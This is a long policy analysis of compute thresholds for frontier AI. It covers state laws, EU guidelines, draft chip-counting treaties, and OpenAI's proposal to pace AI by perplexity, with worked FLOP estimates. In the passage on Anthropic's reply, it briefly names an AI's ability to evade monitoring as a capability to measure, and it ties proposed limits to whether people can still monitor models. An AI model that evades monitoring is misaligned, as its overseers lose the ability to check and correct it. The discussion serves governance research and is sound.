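All three laws omit the federal order's definitions of an operation. They don't specify whether a multiply-add counts as one operation or two, which alone could halve a total. They also don't specify whether to use the hardware-based or architecture-based method, or set a margin of error, whereas the EU guidelines allow 30%. The laws treat integer and floating-point operations alike, which suggests that an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, but none of them confirms this.

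The laws are also unclear about whether discarded work counts. They include "reinforcement learning" in the total but don't specify whether that covers generating the model's answers or only the training steps that follow. In the hypothetical case below, pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the training steps in reinforcement learning take 1.2 × 10^25. The developer trains on a quarter of the tokens the model generates, as in one of the earlier examples.

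| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.0 × 10^25 |
| Plus training steps in reinforcement learning | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Plus generating the answers it used | 9.6 × 10^25 |
| Plus generating the answers it discarded | 1.08 × 10^26 |

The model exceeds the threshold only if the total includes the compute used to generate the discarded answers. Including it fits the laws' wording better, since the developer performed that computation for reinforcement learning, but a developer could argue for the lower total. The laws also don't specify whether to count compute used for failed runs, synthetic data or a teacher model's predictions.

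The laws may also leave a gap when a model passes from one company to another. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and another adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the finished model qualifies as a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use, and neither company used 10^26 FLOP. On that reading, nobody would have the duties attached to the model.

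New York and Illinois require developers to publish reports stating a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but not its compute, parameters or GPU-hours. Developers may also redact trade secrets.

Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents, which could include training records. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of companies that qualify as large frontier developers. A company that wrongly concludes that its largest model is below the 10^26 threshold would not have to hire an auditor who might find the mistake.

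### Estimating an undisclosed model

Outsiders therefore have to work from indirect evidence. In its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, last revised around mid-2025, Epoch AI included 33 models but could put a number on only 25. Its entry for Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic disclosed neither parameters nor GPU-hours, rests on a chain of comparisons:

1. Epoch AI estimated from hardware and training time that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.
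2. Benchmark scores suggested 3.6 × 10^25 for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI concluded that it probably took 1–4 × 10^25, a similar amount to GPT-4.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up successor, so Epoch AI gave it 5 × 10^25.
4. Opus 4 is larger than the Sonnet models and might match "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Epoch AI put it between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

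The cost remark can be checked roughly. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, $30 million buys 15 million hours. At 40% utilisation of the 16-bit peak, those hours provide 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, in the middle of Epoch AI's range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But "a few tens of millions" could mean anything from $20 million to $90 million, which would give 1.4 × 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, before allowing for uncertainty about the price or utilisation.

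The midpoint of the range for Opus 4 on a logarithmic scale is exactly 10^26. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.5 × 10^26 and marks the figure as speculative. Its current database allows for a factor of 30 in either direction for speculative figures, which would give a range from 5 × 10^24 to 4.5 × 10^27. We cannot tell from this evidence whether Opus 4 is above California's threshold, and under the wider range it might even be below the EU's.

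Step 2 depends on estimating compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it knew, leaving out one model or family at a time and predicting the missing compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The method put two models above the EU's threshold when their true compute was below it: Llama 3 70B (estimated at 2.0 × 10^25, actually 6.3 × 10^24) and Qwen2.5 72B (estimated at 1.5 × 10^25, actually 7.9 × 10^24).

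Epoch AI does not apply this method to reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use while answering, so it listed OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without a figure. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the method is least useful for the models the state laws were written to cover.

### Models above the line

At least one model had passed 10^26 before California adopted the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first. Epoch AI based its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 on the training time, the available chips and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Even if that estimate were three times too high, Grok-3 would still exceed the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26.

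Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* nevertheless states that no current model meets the threshold. The article is undated, but it describes SB 53 as signed and refers to a punitive federal order on state AI laws. It describes New York's act as a bill that had passed the legislature and doesn't mention the governor's signature. These details suggest that it was written around December 2025, ten months after Grok-3 came out.

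| Source | Date | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's projections | May 2025 | Grok-3 was the first |
| Epoch AI's list | Around mid-2025 | Grok-3, and possibly Claude Opus 4 |
| Brookings | Probably December 2025 | None |
| Epoch AI's summary of its findings | July 2026 | Grok 4 is the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 |

Brookings adds that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is wrong even without Grok-3, since Llama 3.1 405B had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, more than a third of the threshold. Brookings also says that five to eight companies fall under the law. If no model had reached 10^26 FLOP, those companies could be covered only if each had already started a training run that would exceed it.

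By July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring described "only a handful" of models as above the line in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and 235 by 2030. These counts cover only notable, publicly known models, but the state laws also apply to models that a company uses internally and never releases.

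### The dispute over thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before deployment, and even before training, when nobody can yet test what the model does. Exceeding the threshold should lead to a closer assessment, whose results should determine the developer's precautions.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a similar case. He adds that a compute threshold spares small developers, because a company that can afford a very large training run can also afford to comply. His argument assumes that compute will keep driving progress, and he concedes that major improvements in algorithms would weaken it. He also expects the threshold to rise so that it covers only a few models.

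Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, to support a fixed threshold. Better data, further training and extra computation during use can all make a smaller model outperform a larger one. On this view, a regulator who knew the exact number of operations could still choose the wrong models to examine.

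Later evidence has strengthened Hooker's objection. The news site Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 in mid-2025 and later estimated that GPT-5 took less training compute. If both estimates are right, OpenAI's leading model when California passed SB 53 was below the state's 10^26 threshold. The GPT-4.5 figure is imprecise, though, and an underestimate by a factor of only 1.6 would mean that model was over the threshold.

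If a filter catches too many models, closer assessment will clear the harmless ones. Missing a model is much worse, because no assessment follows. The EU can designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk, but the definitions in the three state laws don't allow this. Hooker's objection therefore applies to these laws more strongly than it needs to under Heim and Koessler's proposal. The laws' revenue test doesn't help, because it only exempts some developers from the strictest duties.

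The federal government has since taken a different approach. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models". Under the order, developers can ask for a decision while a model is still under development, but participation is voluntary. Testing capabilities addresses the risk more directly than counting operations does, but it requires a model developed enough to test.

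Some legislators have based thresholds on spending instead. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. At the price and utilisation assumed earlier, $100 million buys 7 × 10^25 FLOP, not far from the 10^26 line, while $5 million buys only 3.6 × 10^24. A spending threshold is easier to check against a company's accounts, but the computation it represents grows as chips get cheaper.

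### When an error of two times matters

Measurement errors of up to a factor of two hardly matter for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, because the thresholds are ten times apart. Llama 3.1 405B would stay between the EU's upper threshold and the American one, and Grok-3 would stay above 10^26.

The reply fails for more models than one might expect. If an estimate between 10^25 and 10^26 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, only figures between 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 are certain to lie between the two thresholds. The remaining 60% of the interval, measured on a logarithmic scale, is uncertain. The table shows the same calculation for other errors.

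| Possible error, either way | Estimates safe from both thresholds (FLOP) | Uncertain share of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.4–7.1 × 10^25 | 29% |
| 2 times | 2.0–5.0 × 10^25 | 60% |
| 2.2 times | 2.2–4.5 × 10^25 | 68% |
| 3 times | 3.0–3.3 × 10^25 | 95% |

Real models fit this pattern. Of the 25 models with a compute figure in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, 14 were within a factor of two of one of the thresholds. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it thought were below 10^25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they were above it.

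Brookings reports a concern that companies will keep their training runs just below 10^26 to avoid the law. Such a developer would benefit from any ambiguity in the counting rules, and an outside estimate accurate to a factor of two could not show that a run near the threshold had exceeded it.

### Publishing the total

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the total compute used to train each model. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion piece from Epoch AI in *Communications of the ACM*, asked them to do so routinely. None of the award-winning papers at three leading AI conferences in 2021 had stated its training compute unambiguously. The piece argues that publishing the total would help researchers reproduce results, separate the effects of better algorithms from those of more compute, and anticipate new capabilities. Publishing this figure would also give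 regulators a number to work with.

The article asks for the total FLOP of the final training run and the number format. It calls training time and hardware alone "not an acceptable substitute". It also recommends that PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, the main software for training neural networks, include a reliable operation counter, because existing tools sometimes overcount or undercount.

Companies have commercial and safety reasons to keep training compute secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Details of the architecture and data could help a rival copy a method, and the state laws allow companies to redact trade secrets.

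These reasons are weaker for the total than for the details behind it. The total alone would not reveal a model's design, because 10^26 FLOP could come from 400 billion active parameters and about 42 trillion tokens, or from twice as many parameters and half as many tokens. A rival might narrow the possibilities by measuring how fast the model responds. Developers could also give regulators the total in confidence, together with the method and the margin of error.

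New York could require this without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the responsible office adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California has less freedom because legislators removed a provision letting the Attorney General adjust the law's scope by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that only the Legislature can change the definitions.

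The California Department of Technology must, however, recommend each year whether to update them, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple that judgement is, and whether anyone else can verify it. Developers plan large runs in advance, so they can tell whether a run will cross the 10^26 threshold, but this is hard for others to verify as long as developers keep their totals secret.

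## Treaty proposals: counting chips and processing speed

The American state laws rely on developers to count their own operations. Rival governments would have less reason to trust each other's counts, so proposals for international limits on AI often include limits on hardware, which inspectors could check for themselves. No such treaty exists, but several drafts are specific enough to compare.

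### Why count hardware

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AI chips are easier to govern than software because they are scarce, expensive and hard to make. Anyone can copy software at almost no cost, alter it and send it across a border. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Chips also take up space and draw power, about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. An inspector can count them and record how long they run without seeing a model's design or training data.

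*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of such an agreement. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they note that nobody can reliably predict this before training, so the treaty limits training compute instead. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who would see the code and data. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

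These limits are far below the thresholds now in law. The draft would prohibit a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) and require approval even for one the size of Llama 3.2 1B's (about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP). Scher and colleagues set the limits low partly because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, two years from now a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

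### The limits compared

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four: those of Scher and colleagues, Aguirre, Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Miotti and colleagues. "Regulated" in the table means that an activity must be licensed, monitored or reported.

| Proposal | Prohibited total (FLOP) | Prohibited speed (FLOP/s) | Regulated total (FLOP) | Regulated speed or chips |
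|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | none | 10^22 | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s |

A limit on speed restricts how fast operations accumulate, so converting it into a total requires a running time and a utilisation. Sixteen H100s have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation for a year:

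16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 = 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

The next table does the same for the other limits. Its last column shows how long a cluster at the speed limit would take to reach the corresponding total in the same proposal.

| Limit | H100s needed at 16-bit peak | FLOP in a year at 40% | Time to reach the proposal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 18 days to 10^22, 5 years to 10^24 |
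| 10^17 FLOP/s | 101 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 years to 10^25 |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,011 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 months to 10^25 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,100 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 7.9 years to 10^27 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 9.5 months to 10^27 |

If Miotti and colleagues' speed limits apply to training clusters, they are much stricter than the accompanying limits on total training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s, whose combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s exceeds the higher speed limit. The run's total compute was only a 26th of 10^27 FLOP.

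Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s restricts the running of finished models, so the last row only compares scale. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the capped rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. They also apply 10^18 FLOP/s to hardware, requiring extra verification for tightly linked clusters that can reach that speed. The revoked American order of 2023 also covered hardware, requiring companies to report clusters with a peak of 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. The cluster of 100,000 H100s that xAI completed in July 2024 has about that peak at 16-bit speed.

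The totals are not fully comparable either. Aguirre would count a teacher model's entire training towards the total for a student distilled from it, while the European Commission excludes that training. Including it raises the total more than fivefold for the student that DeepSeek built on Llama 3.1 8B.

### How the assumptions change the result

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others at one year, 40% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic.

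| Assumption changed | 16 H100s (FLOP) | Cluster with a 16-bit peak of 10^20 FLOP/s (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Three months | 5.0 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Two years | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 20% utilisation | 1.0 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^26 |
| 60% utilisation | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 4.0 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

Together, the lowest assumptions give 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP for the 16 H100s, and the highest give 1.2 × 10^24, 48 times as much. In their own calculation, Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and found that 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

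The 8-bit row probably overstates what a real run would achieve. DeepSeek-V3 trained mostly in 8-bit and averaged 385 TFLOP/s per chip. At that speed, sixteen chips would perform 1.9 × 10^23 operations in a year, almost the same as in the 16-bit case.

### H100-equivalents and Total Processing Performance

A treaty that counts chips needs a way to compare different models. Scher and colleagues use the "H100-equivalent", the computing capacity of one H100. They define it both as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and by Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure used in American export controls on chips:

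TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-adds per second × bit length

Since datasheets also count a multiply-add as two operations, TPP is the datasheet's dense peak in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits.

| Chip and number format | Peak (TFLOP/s) | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
| V100, 16-bit | 125 | 16 | 2,000 |
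| V100, 32-bit | 15.7 | 32 | 502 |

The two results for the H100 differ by 0.05% because of rounding. Halving the number of bits doubles the chip's speed, so the product of bits and speed stays the same. By this measure, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100 and a V100 as about an eighth.

The V100 doesn't fit this pattern because its 16-bit peak is eight times its 32-bit peak, not twice, so its TPP depends on the format. The definition in the draft treaty doesn't specify which format's value to use. TPP also excludes the speed of the links between chips, so the H800 has the same TPP as the H100 despite its slower links.

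The number 15,824 appears twice in the draft with different meanings, which can cause confusion. It is both the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and the combined speed of 16 H100s in TFLOP/s (989 × 16 chips). The TPP of 16 H100s is 253,184.

TPP gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, whereas the Commission's guidelines count every operation equally. If a cluster switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training at the same utilisation, its operations per day double, but its size in H100-equivalents doesn't change. For DeepSeek-V3, which performed about 85% of its operations in 8-bit, weighting by bit length would reduce the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to 1.9 × 10^24.

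TPP suits chips because an owner can use a chip in any format it supports, and a measure of capacity shouldn't depend on that choice. For a finished run, equal counting is better supported, since DeepSeek's tests found almost no loss of quality from 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues use TPP for chips, but for training runs they count either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. An 8-bit operation therefore counts as one, and a 32-bit operation would presumably count as two.

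A limit in FLOP/s that doesn't name a number format is harder to apply. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The B200's 16-bit peak is only a little over twice the H100's, so the tenfold ratio probably compares H100s working in 16-bit with B200s working in a shorter format. 100 B200s would count as roughly 230 H100-equivalents.

### Hardware records as evidence

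Erben and colleagues prefer hardware-based measurement even for ordinary regulation, because it works for any training technique without exposing the model's design. It also counts the small operations that the usual formula ignores. A cloud provider can confirm much of the record, and developers have a financial reason to keep it accurate.

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept the average number of GPUs in use, their average utilisation and the total running time instead of a log for each chip. Submitting individual logs would be unwieldy because in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

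A regulator would then compare the result with the developer's architecture-based estimate, and could also check it against energy use. At one kilowatt per H100, including cooling and other equipment, a run that used 10 gigawatt-hours took about 10 million H100-hours. That is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation, but the typical range of 20–60% gives 7.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^25. The regulator therefore couldn't tell from energy use alone whether the run exceeded the EU's threshold.

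The third check uses a cloud provider's records of which chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on the training run, but this is true only if the calculation assumes the chips ran at peak speed in their fastest number format. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 90 days could perform at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit and 1.54 × 10^25 in 8-bit. If the developer used only 16-bit arithmetic, a run on those chips must have stayed below the 10^25 threshold. In 8-bit, it would have needed 65% utilisation to reach the threshold, which is unlikely but possible.

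Cloud records are less independent when the developer and the provider belong to the same company. The EU would also have trouble demanding them, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for records to support their own reports.

Governments could check large clusters without cooperation more easily than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellite images reliably identify data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, a cluster that size performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations in a year. Outside observation could therefore support a limit near 10^26, but a limit of 10^24 would depend much more on declarations, sales records and inspections. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them,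 though knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

### Capacity and operations

Hardware records are weaker evidence of what the chips were doing. When several programs share a GPU, its utilisation log doesn't show how much of the work each one did. If a quarter of the recorded work served customers, treating it all as training would overstate the training compute by a third. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest number format in such cases, which doubles the estimate for 16-bit training that shares chips with 8-bit inference. They accept the overestimate because it is cautious, but it could make a permitted run near a limit look like a violation.

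Shared chips are also a problem when the rules exclude some kinds of work, as the Commission's guidelines exclude evaluations and the training of reward models. A developer could run the excluded work on separate chips, but moving data between them and the training chips might slow the training. Erben and colleagues prefer to avoid such exclusions.

Even when a chip trains only one model, its running time is a more reliable guide to how many operations it could have performed than to how many it did. In the hours reported for Llama 3.1 405B, the chips could have performed about three times as many 16-bit operations as the formula gives. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, they could have performed more than 50 times as many. Capacity can therefore rule out a large training run if it is too low, but it can't prove that one took place.

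*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed which tools could narrow this gap. Cloud billing records are usable now. Software that classifies workloads by their power use, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but only where operators cooperated. Power data alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

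Chips that securely count their own operations would measure compute more directly. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, which engineers use to find faults, but they lack the security a treaty would need. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions and another four years to deploy them widely. Such a counter would still include recalculated results, which the Commission excludes, and could not distinguish training from use without other evidence.

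Scher and colleagues would fill that gap by having operators declare what their chips are doing and inspectors rerun some of the declared work. This could confirm the operations performed as well as the chips' capacity, but it may require access to code and data, which counting chips was supposed to avoid.

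## The perplexity proposal: limits based on prediction instead of computation

Thresholds and treaty limits on training compute are based on the assumption that more operations mean a more capable model. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested basing limits on how well a model predicts text, a measure closer to capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for AI companies to slow down together. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news report, points out that his call left open how to measure their pace.

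### What perplexity measures

Perplexity measures how well a pre-trained language model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. This is the same quantity as the loss that training reduces, but measured on new text, where memorising the training data doesn't help.

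Suppose model A gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 40% and 20%, while model B gives them 60%, 50% and 40%:

Model A: loss = (0.69 + 0.92 + 1.61) / 3 = 1.07, perplexity = e^1.07 = 2.9

Model B: loss = (0.51 + 0.69 + 0.92) / 3 = 0.71, perplexity = e^0.71 = 2.0

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

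*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed this measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards. Pachocki also published OpenAI's results, measured on a fixed sample of its internal code. The table uses the values in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The table's last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities.

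| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

### The faster fall since early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

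The later rate is based on models from only nine months, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The blogger doubts this but mentions, as another possible problem, that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

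A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer pieces leaves more to predict in each piece. For example, a model with an average loss of 0.90 per token over 1,000 tokens has a total loss of 900. If a new tokenizer needs 900 tokens for that text, an equally good model will have a loss of 1.00 per token. Without a correction, the tokenizer change could have hidden some progress after GPT-4. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again.

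Better methods, better data and more computation could all have contributed to the fall. Outsiders can't separate these causes because OpenAI's chart doesn't show training compute, which Raschka would like to see. Cotra and colleagues discuss how to interpret the fall and what further data would help.

In the 2020 scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05. With unchanged methods, compute would have had to grow about 1.6-fold a year to produce the earlier rate and about 40-fold a year to produce the later one. It actually grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The required growth rates are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the exponent comes from older models and different text, but steady growth in compute doesn't explain either part of the curve well.

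In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI was catching up and criticises METR for leaving this explanation out. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of research at once and used its reserve computing capacity. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as the product of two years of research. The explanation fits both the flat part of the curve and the sudden fall, though gw doesn't claim to have proved it. If it is right, the recent rate reflects both better methods and more compute, and part of it is temporary.

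### What better methods do to a fixed threshold

By the same scaling law, lowering the loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 with unchanged methods would take about 37 times as much compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the lower loss would require 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the American threshold of 10^26. If better methods reduced the requirement tenfold, a developer could train an equally good predictor with 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state laws would not cover it.

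In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured such savings by combining public training methods and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold reduction a year in their draft treaty.

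By October 2026, three years after the 10^26 threshold first appeared, a capability that originally took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.5 × 10^25 at the slower rate of improvement and 3.7 × 10^24 at the faster one. The second figure is below even the EU's threshold.

Small experiments may not give the right rate for the largest models. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can store more. They also think better model designs mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible. Some methods save more compute as runs grow. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, where a mixture-of-experts design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP.

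Recent models suggest that the problem is real. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's largest models could still be above 10^26 FLOP.

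Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If methods improve threefold a year, a tenfold reduction offsets about two years of progress. The disclosure also matters for treaties, because satellite images reliably reveal only data centres large enough to perform about 10^26 operations in a year. As backslashN argues, monitoring large clusters gives less protection if developers can train frontier models on smaller ones.

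### The proposed limits

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

A week later, Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

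The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman gave no number for it. They also didn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. At the rate METR found for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, so there may be little time to settle these details.

### Anthropic's reply

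Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on an index of overall capability.

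| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Three Claude models with nearly the same loss differ less, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

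Data from a longer period support Kaplan. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so a limit based on loss alone would have missed that acceleration.

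Kaplan also argues that developers can change the measured loss by organising training or formatting the test differently. A limit on pre-training would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use the time to find better training methods, which would let them advance quickly once the limit loosened. He prefers to combine several measures, including AI's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

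### Perplexity and training compute compared

Perplexity avoids most of the counting problems in earlier sections. It depends only on the model's predictions, so nobody needs to know the chips' utilisation, the number format, the active parameters or the number of loops. It also reflects improvements in data and methods that an operation count misses. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, a METR employee, speaking personally, preferred it to compute for this reason.

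Training compute is easier to know in advance than loss because a developer chooses it when planning a run. This is one reason Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter. Before training starts, the developer can only forecast loss, and a new method can make the forecast wrong. But the developer can measure loss during the run and stop when it reaches the limit.

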